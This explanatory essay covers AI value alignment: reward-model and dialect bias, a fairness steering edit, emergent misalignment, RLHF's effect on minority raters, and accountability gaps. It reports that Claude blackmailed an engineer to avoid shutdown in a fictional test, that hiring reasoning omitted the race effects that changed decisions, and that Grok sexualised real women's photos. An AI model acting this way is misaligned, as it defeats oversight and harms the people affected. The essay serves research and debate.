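Some of the disagreement arises before raters are involved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same method to compare reward models built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma, and traced differences in their values to the original language models. The differences persisted even when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A company that builds on someone else's model can therefore end up with values that none of its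 raters expressed. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to correct this.

Reward models fail the first check on dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) scored paired texts in the two varieties of English and found that eight of ten reward models favoured one variety on average, but every one of them switched its preference depending on the topic. Words found only in the dialect scored higher than words found only in standard English, so the models were not simply penalising the dialect's vocabulary. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites earlier work in which reward models often scored the dialect lower, so the evidence is mixed, and much less consistent than the evidence on language models' own ratings.

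A bias in a reward model's scores does not necessarily reach the chatbot trained on them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. The model scored the answers systematically higher when the prompt was the White or male version. Suppose three answers score 5, 6 and 7 under one prompt and 7, 8 and 9 under the other. A common training method compares each answer with the average for its own prompt, so under both prompts the answers count as −1, 0 and +1, and the two-point bonus disappears.

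The study found a second tendency that does not cancel out. The reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, so training would reward a language model for answering the two people differently. An auditor who measured only the bonus would have found a real bias but missed the one that affects the answers users get.

### Making a model notice race, or stopping it

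In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that alignment training can make bias worse by making a model less likely to notice race. They gave 9,232 prompts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one from before alignment training and one from after. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

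| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment training | After | An unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with explicit stereotypes | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

The researchers then took a smaller version of the model and copied its internal activity for the words "black" and "white" into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. Before alignment training, the activity fitted both meanings about equally, but afterwards it mostly fitted colour. Sun and colleagues think that when a model does not represent race, it does not apply the caution it learned for racial topics.

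They tested this by making the smaller model more aware of race. Replacing its activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial cut them to 42.4%. Agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell. But when they changed all the layers of the network, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time. Changing only the early layers reduced this to 3.7%.

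However, the headline result may partly reflect the colour of guns, if the model reads "black" as a colour when it pairs the word with "revolver". Adding a word that made the colour meaning explicit left the rate almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Replacing the colours with names such as DeShawn and Jake brought the rate below 50%, to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its cause, which is a reasonable standard for a product that the public uses. But the experiment is better evidence that the model's caution depends on recognising when race is the subject than that alignment training made the model more hostile to Black people.

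Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to stop models from using race at all. They gave models CVs that were identical apart from signs of the applicant's race or gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and this worked in a simple version of the task. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11.

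The gaps varied unpredictably in size, but they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men in every model and at every company the researchers tried. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's careers page were responsible, but removing them made little difference. Asking three leading models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

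This result and the dialect studies together make it hard to attribute to models any single goal concerning Black people. A model might favour an applicant because of her name and then mark down her cover letter for its dialect. The studies used different models and tasks, so the two effects would not necessarily cancel out.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one scenario, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This matters for accountability because an employer has to be able to explain its decisions. An employer that passes on the model's stated reasons may give a rejected applicant a plausible explanation that leaves out the effect of race or gender.

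Their repair works on the model's internal activity, which at each step is a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged the vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, *u*, that carries information about race. They then found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, *b*, and moved every vector *v* to it:

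v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far the vector v lies along the direction u. If one group averages 7 and the other 3, the midpoint is 5, and the edit sets every applicant's value to 5. That direction then carries no information about an applicant's group. The edit doesn't change the part of the vector at right angles to u.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using made-up scenarios with no such clue. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two races and two genders. The edit also requires access to a model's internals. An employer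 that rents a model over the internet normally lacks that access, so it would depend on the developer to make the edit.

Whether a model should ignore race or take it into account depends on what the deployer uses it for, so the two repairs conflict less than they seem to. A screening tool loses nothing by ignoring race, because race should make no difference to who gets an interview. A chatbot needs to recognize that race is the subject when a user describes racial discrimination at work. No general fact about the model's goals can settle which repair is right.

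### Whether models value some people's lives more than others'

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim that models have values of their own. The researchers made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, a number meant to capture how much the model prefers it. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When asked open questions with no list of options, the largest models named their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

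Mazeika and colleagues then varied the number of lives at stake in different countries. For each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. The point at which two countries' curves give equal utility provides an exchange rate between them. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers note that it may deny any such preference when someone asks outright.

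Some caution is warranted about the number ten, because a large exchange rate can have two causes. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁)/a. The rate can be large because the model strongly prefers one country, which makes b₂ − b₁ large, or because its answers hardly depend on how many people are at stake, which makes *a* small. When *a* is small, even a slight preference between countries can produce a large rate.

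Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the finding more directly. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country, GPT-4o produced a hierarchy like the one Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. Khan and colleagues concluded that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask about them.

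Their other experiments support this. Reversing the order of the answers to opinion questions, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted five leading models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A model's answers on one or two cultural dimensions predicted its overall cultural grouping little better than chance, but the same was true of real countries, so this result does not prove that a model has no values. Khan and colleagues also used a different method to calculate preferences, and they do not claim that such measurements are always invalid.

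The preference between countries clearly fails the rewording check, but the neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o values everyone equally. Hofmann and colleagues found models that gave warm answers about African Americans by name and harsh ones about their dialect, and "No preference" could hide a bias in the same way the warm answers did. A system that decides where to send the only free ambulance has no neutral option, so a slight leaning that never shows on a five-point scale could decide who gets help. To learn whether the hierarchy matters, researchers would have to test it on decisions like that one. The open questions in *Utility Engineering* come closer to such a test than the exchange rates do.

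### Whether a repair carries over

Training can change a model much more broadly than anyone intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task could make it hostile on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, since the same model behaves badly on some questions and normally on others. They could partly predict which questions would lead to bad behavior from the model's internal activity before the narrow training began.

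Training changes the model's behaviour even on subjects that the training data never covered, which a list of separate habits would not explain. This is the best evidence in favour of talking about what a model wants. But the change is uneven, which counts against the idea that the model has acquired one new goal. For a company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes, testing it only on the new task is therefore not enough.

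If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after finding that Claude would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Their tests also gave the model chances to sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always resisted temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who relied on the test would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

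The researchers then tried training on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This worked as well on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit. Another method, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

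Earlier training affects what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. A set of examples that removes a bias from one company's model may therefore have a different effect on another's.

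Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail and sabotage, so applying their results to discrimination is an inference. It fits what happened to GPT-3.5, whose training improved its answers about a named group but did not change its treatment of the dialect. Similarly, training on near-copies of a test improved the test score and little else. If the inference holds, a developer should spend less effort collecting examples of polite answers about race and more explaining why a dialect is not evidence of laziness or guilt. The developer should then test the model on names, colleges and ways of writing that the training never mentioned.

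This may not work as well for bias. A model that considers blackmail usually writes about it, and the successful training gave the model better reasons as it weighed what to do. In the hiring experiments, the model's reasoning never mentioned race, even when race changed the decision. Good reasons for ignoring race may have little effect on a model that does not treat race as relevant to the decision.

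## Whose wants an aligned system serves

A system's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Even if a developer trained out every unintended bias and the system did exactly what its principal wanted, it could still do a lot of harm, because the principal may want something that hurts other people or may never have thought about them.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though in practice these may be different companies. Christiano's definition of alignment describes direct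 alignment.

In one of their examples, an engineer called Mark builds a recommender system to keep people on a social network, and it makes the users more politically polarised. In one version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. He gave the system a narrower goal than the one he really had, so direct alignment has failed. In the other version, he learns about the polarisation and carries on. The system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

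As with Impact Pro, nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying the model alone. An investigator would need to know what Mark wanted and what he did once he found out. Mark could also be tempted to lie. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe intentions directly and that people can easily reconstruct them afterwards, so almost any harm can later pass as "unintended". Negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time, and Großmann thinks we should likewise judge alignment against a target fixed in advance. A company that wrote down its system's purpose before releasing it would find it harder to change its story later.

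### Which harms society accepts

Korinek and Balwit explain the gap between the two kinds of alignment with the economic idea of an externality, an effect on people who did not agree to it and receive no compensation. Surveillance systems impose externalities on the people they watch, and unfair screening systems impose them on applicants.

Social alignment doesn't require eliminating all externalities. When a company uses AI to improve its products, its competitors lose customers, and most societies allow that. A system that puts some people out of work may still be worth having if it creates enough value, particularly if taxes on it go to those who lost their jobs. Someone therefore has to decide which harms are acceptable, and people disagree about that.

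The disagreement causes a technical problem as well as a political one. Suppose three voters rank three policies in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting cannot pick a best policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some mild conditions, no way of combining people's rankings always produces a consistent group ranking unless it lets one person dictate the result.

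Korinek and Balwit therefore don't require a complete ranking. Nearly everyone may agree that A is better than B and C, even if they disagree about which of B and C is better. On their definition, a system violates social alignment only when it goes against the part of the ranking on which people broadly agree. This makes the idea usable, but many disputes in AI ethics are about choices like the one between B and C. "Near-universal agreement" can also leave out the few people whom a system hurts most.

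### The operator's wishes and the user's wishes

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why the principal's identity matters. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI then changed the model's instructions to stop this. If the company had wanted its chatbot to share its owner's politics, this behaviour would have been good direct alignment, and the people affected would have been users who thought they were getting an independent answer. The change suggests that xAI didn't want the behaviour, or at least didn't want it once people had noticed, which is the same difficulty as with Mark.

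In January 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok turn photographs of real women into sexualised images without the women's consent. Grok did what those users asked. A model that understood such requests better would have made things worse for the women in the photographs, who gave no instructions. They needed a model that refused, which required a developer that wanted it to refuse and could make it do so reliably.

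Some definitions of safety would not help her either. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, measures a system's safety by how well it avoids harmful malfunctions in the uses its makers intended. In Baum's example, terrorists cut off essential services with a system built to attack critical infrastructure. The system never malfunctions, so it is perfectly safe by this definition, though plainly unethical. Baum accepts this odd result because including morality in the definition of safety would blur two questions. That is a reasonable choice for a philosopher, but a company that advertises a product as "safe" in this sense has promised very little to third parties.

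### Choosing principles when people disagree

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) lists six things a system could be aligned with, and the request for a sexualised image shows how they differ. A system aligned with the user's instructions makes the image. One aligned with his intentions makes the image he had in mind, even if he described it badly. One aligned with his revealed preferences (what his behaviour suggests he likes) might offer him more such images. Aligning it with the preferences he would have if rational and well informed may not prevent this, since a well-informed person can still want to humiliate someone.

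The fifth option is the user's interests, or what is objectively good for him. Gabriel thinks that a system designed to respect a whole group's interests would be less likely to hurt people, but it would still need a way to weigh one person's interests against another's. Stealing may also be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle him to steal. The last option is values, which here means that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel prefers this option, partly because moral principles can leave people free to direct a system while limiting what it does to others.

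To decide whose values AI should follow, Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, thinks we should ask whether there is a fair way to choose principles while people still disagree about morality. He thinks this is better than trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel considers three possible ways to choose principles fairly.

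The most familiar approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since traditions as different as Islam and Confucianism support them. But they are most widely accepted as a list of things nobody may do to you, which gives a system little guidance about what it should do. Codes of AI ethics are weaker evidence of agreement. A review of 84 codes found that they converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed over what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

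Another approach, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, is to consider what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone who might turn out to be either the user or the woman in the photograph would find the decision about the image easy. Gabriel suggests, more tentatively, that people in this position might want AI to benefit the worst-off first.

The last option is to combine people's actual views. Adding up preferences is problematic because of Arrow's impossibility theorem, and because people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less. Gabriel is more hopeful about voting and public discussion, which can make principles legitimate in a way that a philosopher's argument cannot.

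Großmann objects that all this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. It does, but that helps somewhat with accountability. A court or a parliament would struggle to examine whether a company chose the correct values, but it could much more easily ask who took part in the choice and whether anyone from the affected groups had a say.

Even complete moral agreement would not settle how a product should behave. In Baum's story, everybody accepts the same moral theory and builds it into their robots. The Jones family sends its robot out for groceries, and it never comes back. It has gone to dig wells, because under the theory a robot should help those in greatest need before it does chores for the comfortable.

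### What preference training does to a minority

Chatbot developers mostly rely on ratings instead of these procedures, and the usual way of training on ratings can almost erase a minority's view. Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a request for a joke, and 70% of raters prefer answer A, while 30% prefer B because they find A degrading.

The reward model gives the answers scores, r(A) and r(B). The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the scores:

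P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

To match the ratings, this has to equal 0.7, which gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the chatbot would drift towards whatever strange text happened to score best. The weight of the penalty is β, and the penalty itself is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₀ is the probability of an answer before training and p is its probability afterwards, the best possible trade-off between score and penalty is

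p(A)/p(B) = (p₀(A)/p₀(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, a common choice, then dividing 0.847 by 0.1 gives 8.47, and e^8.47 is about 4,800. The trained chatbot is therefore about 4,800 times as likely to give A as B, although three in ten raters preferred B.

| Raters who prefer A | A is likelier than B by a factor of (β = 1) | A is likelier than B by a factor of (β = 0.1) |
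|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4,800 |
| 80% | 4 | 1,050,000 |

When β is 1, the chatbot gives A seven times in ten, matching the split among raters. When β is 0.1, it gives A almost every time. This can happen without any rater being prejudiced, and the reward model has recorded the split correctly, so the problem is different from the biases inside reward models described earlier.

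The calculation assumes that there are enough ratings to fit the scores exactly, that every rating counts equally, and that training reaches the best possible trade-off. Real training often stops well short of that trade-off, so the real ratio could be very different from 4,800. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, has no separate reward model but is designed to reach the same result.

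The most important assumption is that all the raters share one set of scores. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the 30% who chose B as noise, as if they had the same scores as everyone else and chose B by chance. It also records which answer a rater preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose that, compared with B, answer A is worth 1 point to each of seven raters who find it slightly funnier, and −5 to each of three who find it degrading. The total is 7 − 15 = −8, so even someone who only wanted to maximise overall satisfaction should choose B.

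Researchers have proposed ways to protect people in the minority. MaxMin-RLHF learns separate scores for different groups of raters, then trains the model to maximize the score of the worst-off group. In the example, it would choose B, because A leaves the minority at −5 and B leaves nobody below zero. Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so developers can see when raters disagree. Variational preference learning estimates what kind of user the model is serving and adjusts the scores to match.

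Each of these leaves something for people to decide. With MaxMin-RLHF, the result depends on which groups the method picks out, and a small group inside a larger one can still lose. Fitting answers to the user works well for jokes, where the reader is usually the one who might be offended, but it would not help the woman whose photograph someone else uploaded. Her preferences would affect the scores only if the developer had asked people in her position to rate such images.

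### Whose values researchers have in mind

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 91% did not name any particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Most (79%) neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated answers, and the number was usually below 100.

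The sample has some limits. The researchers began with four well-known papers, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and worked down from the most cited, keeping those that dealt seriously with values. All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or training helpful assistants, so it isn't very surprising that papers citing them use preferences. A sample that started from political philosophy would have looked different, and one that included work from 2025 and 2026 might have too.

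The annotators, who were also the paper's authors, put their overall agreement at about 85%, but agreement across the fifteen questions in their table of results averages about 70%. They settled some disagreements by discussion, which may explain the difference. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing.

The finding about definitions is less reliable than it looks. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.22 for this question, 0.47 for whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 0.30 for whether it specified whose values it meant. So the exact percentages deserve little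 weight. The broad pattern is more believable because the annotators' count of papers that gave no number of raters supports it, and because some of the papers acknowledge it openly. As Smart and colleagues note, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions said that the method aligned the model mostly with the preferences of the company's raters and researchers.

Researchers can defend leaving open whose wants an aligned system serves. One OpenAI paper in the sample says that researchers don't need to solve the philosophy of human values before making a very capable system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. That seems right, since people with very different values want to stay alive. The argument is less convincing for a product already in use, where someone has to decide what counts as an insult or a harm. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that even "harmless" means different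 things across and within communities, while powerful companies with their own agendas increasingly control the systems. If a paper doesn't say whose interpretation of "harmless" it used, it probably used that of whoever wrote the raters' instructions.

### Whether solving alignment would give its owners too much power

If alignment means doing what the operator wants, better alignment should make operators more powerful. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider an extreme case of this worry: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. They think a misaligned AGI might disempower humanity. But an aligned one would serve whoever controlled it, and they quote the philosopher Simon Friederich's warning that such people might have "power that is far superior to that provided by any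 technology today". An operator could not use a system that kept pursuing its own goals to carry out a long plan to dominate everyone else.

They then show that this doesn't follow from the meaning of the word. A system aligned with the goals of group A gives no weight to the goals of anyone outside A, so outsiders have no protection. But if A includes every being with moral claims, no such being is outside it. The danger therefore depends on who is in A, and the argument becomes one about what developers will build.

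They are fairly gloomy about this because alignment techniques work for almost any goal. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles, acknowledged that the method would also make "pernicious systems" easier to train. Training a model to be helpful also makes it more useful to people with bad aims, and training it to be harmless only partly offsets this, since users keep finding ways around its refusals. Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it, but someone with access to its weights (the numbers that training produces) can retrain it to drop the refusals altogether.

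Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish systems that keep the goals they were given from systems that follow their owner's goals as these change. A system of the first kind would be little help to an owner who later decided to seize power, but for the same reason it would be harder to correct if its original goals turned out to be mistaken.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives a reason to expect group A to be small. As models grow, the expertise and computing power needed to understand or copy them become concentrated in a few institutions, and alignment depends more on whose knowledge and values count there. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper argues that AI companies have an interest in describing catastrophic risk as a technical problem of alignment, because solving it on their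 terms might bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. This interest is a good reason to examine companies' claims about alignment carefully, though it doesn't make those claims false.

The main reply is that nobody can impose fair limits on a system that cannot be steered. On Korinek and Balwit's account, society normally governs AI by imposing norms on operators, who then have to make their systems comply. This works only if the operators obey the norms and the systems do what the operators want. Suppose a law bans sexualised images of real people without their consent, and a company sincerely tries to obey it. If the company can't get its model to refuse requests for such images, the law can punish the company afterwards but can't protect the people depicted.

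Power that an operator loses does not necessarily pass to the public, either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum, and that several parties can lose it at once. If a company cannot control its own system, its customers and the government may not be able to either. In the comments on his post, Casper wrote that he didn't oppose work on alignment, and compared this to being glad that nuclear weapons don't go off by accident. He complained that the leading companies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness deserved, and that progress on it could speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous. A reader objected that being able to control or align powerful AI would change the prospects for building institutions and for global coordination.

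However, this reply assumes that someone will run the system. If nobody can steer a system, a government can still limit it by banning it, and Korinek and Balwit include prohibition among the tools for uses that society finds too harmful. Steering is necessary only for those who want to use the system and have it behave. In practice, though, steering is hard to do without, because companies and governments already use such systems, and a ban needs enough political power to overcome the people who profit from them.

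So being able to steer AI systems makes fair limits possible, but not necessarily likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that AI can concentrate power even when it behaves as its operators intend, but that this alone does not establish a catastrophe. Someone predicting one also has to explain why courts, elections and other usual means of correction would fail. Spreading powerful systems widely is not necessarily safe either, since it makes them harder to monitor. The objection about power is strongest when the operator is someone these means can't correct. Alignment research has its strongest case when a regulator can give an operator orders that the operator can't make the system follow.

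## Whether a machine's goals take responsibility away from people

If a company cannot control its AI system and the system hurts someone, the company can say that it never asked for the harm and that the system was pursuing a goal of its own. If this excuse is valid, a machine's goals can take responsibility away from people. Even if it isn't, talk about what machines want could do damage, because people might believe the excuse. Philosophers have argued about whether it is valid, and psychologists have begun to test whether people accept it.

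### Old ways of avoiding blame

Such excuses are older than machine learning. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a 1996 essay, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to have caused the harm. Another is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when a bank clerk says "the computer won't let me." Lastly, software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for what the programs do.

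Only the scapegoat barrier has much to do with a machine's goals. A company whose software had no goals could still point to its many subcontractors, the inevitability of bugs, or the licence agreement the customer accepted.

Calling a system "autonomous" is a modern form of the scapegoat barrier. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use the word for a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral laws. Someone who takes the engineers' term in the philosophers' sense can offer "autonomous behavior" as what Medsker and Virmani call a terminal explanation, which seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible. But when a system deletes a company's live database, people have given it permission to delete things, designed its training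 and decided to deploy it.

The warning is a good one, but an inquiry can continue after someone explains a system's behavior by its goal. If we say that the CoinRun player wanted to reach the end of the level, we can still ask why it learned that goal, which leads back to the people who chose its training levels. Medsker and Virmani go too far when they write that a system's apparent decisions always reflect objectives and constraints that people chose, because nobody chose the goal that player learned.

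### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A more serious version of the excuse is that nobody could have known what the machine would do. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how we ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An operating manual, written or merely understood, describes what to expect and so transfers control to the operator.

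Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. Machines that learn during use change the rules they act on, so their makers and operators cannot predict everything they will do.
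3. For some of what these machines do, therefore, no person has enough control to be justly held responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because they do jobs that simpler ones cannot.
5. So there will be a growing number of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The argument also needs the assumption that the machine itself can't be responsible, which most philosophers in this debate accept.

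In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but not that it will never strand anyone while it is learning. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child.

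Neither machine has a goal that its makers would reject. The makers wanted short waiting times and efficient walking, but they didn't foresee how the machines would achieve them. Matthias's argument is therefore about unpredictability, and a learned goal matters to it only as another possible source of unpredictability. So if alignment researchers can tell developers what a system is really pursuing, its behaviour becomes more predictable and the responsibility gap gets smaller.

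Matthias wrote that nobody could look at the information stored inside a neural network. That is no longer entirely true, because Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised a direction in hiring models that carried information about race. A developer today who could have made such a check but didn't has a weaker excuse than one in 2004. Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning while people use them. A developer that fixes a language model's weights before release can test the finished product, though not in every situation the model will meet.

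The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. Someone who can't predict a particular accident may still know that accidents of that kind will happen. Matthias dismisses this, saying that a statistic about how many lifts work nearly perfectly is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. But we often blame people for taking risks. A company that sells fireworks knowing that one in 500 goes off early is responsible for selling them, even though it can't say which customer will lose a finger. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

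The remaining gap in responsibility is narrower. It covers harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from a system that its developer tested with proper care. Such harms surely exist, but a company would have to show that its own case was one of them, and it could not do so just by saying that the system learned the behaviour by itself.

### When the blame lands on the nearest person

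In practice, someone is usually blamed for an accident, and Elish argues that it is often a human operator who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. French investigators listed poor feedback from the aircraft's systems, inadequate training, and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up on this model and was replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

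The certification standards made the pilots' position worse. Under them, an autopilot was working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Yet decades of research had found that people are bad at taking over suddenly, and that they lose skill and attention when a machine does most of the flying. Because the autopilot had met its standard, under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

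Something similar happened after the Uber crash in Tempe. The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish does not think that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had pointed to the software. The manufacturer got the blame. Because these cases were selected, they don't show how often operators become crumple zones, but they suggest that blame depends partly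 on how quickly a story breaks and whether the operator could see that something was wrong.

Insisting that machines can't be at fault doesn't by itself shift blame to the people who built them, because a pilot or a safety driver may be blamed instead. This complicates the worry that talking about machines as agents lets builders avoid blame. Nobody claimed that Air France's autopilot wanted anything. The public story was that the machine had worked and the humans had failed, which also benefited the manufacturer.

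Operators can also miss out on credit when no harm occurs. Medsker and Virmani's article on AIhub adds that people in the crumple zone often correct an AI system's mistakes unnoticed, and that the system then gets the credit for being reliable.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), disagrees with pessimists who want to stop building autonomous machines and with optimists who want to bridge the responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what a machine did to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not fit targets for blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody take it.

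The second half of the dilemma still leaves people with grounds for complaint. Nobody is to blame when lightning burns down a house, and we don't call that a responsibility gap. But unlike with lightning, a company may make money by putting an unpredictable machine among people. The people it hurts can then reasonably ask why the arrangement left no one answerable, even if they would be wrong to look for a culprit. Tigard's argument counts against the idea that a guilty person is missing, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was acceptable.

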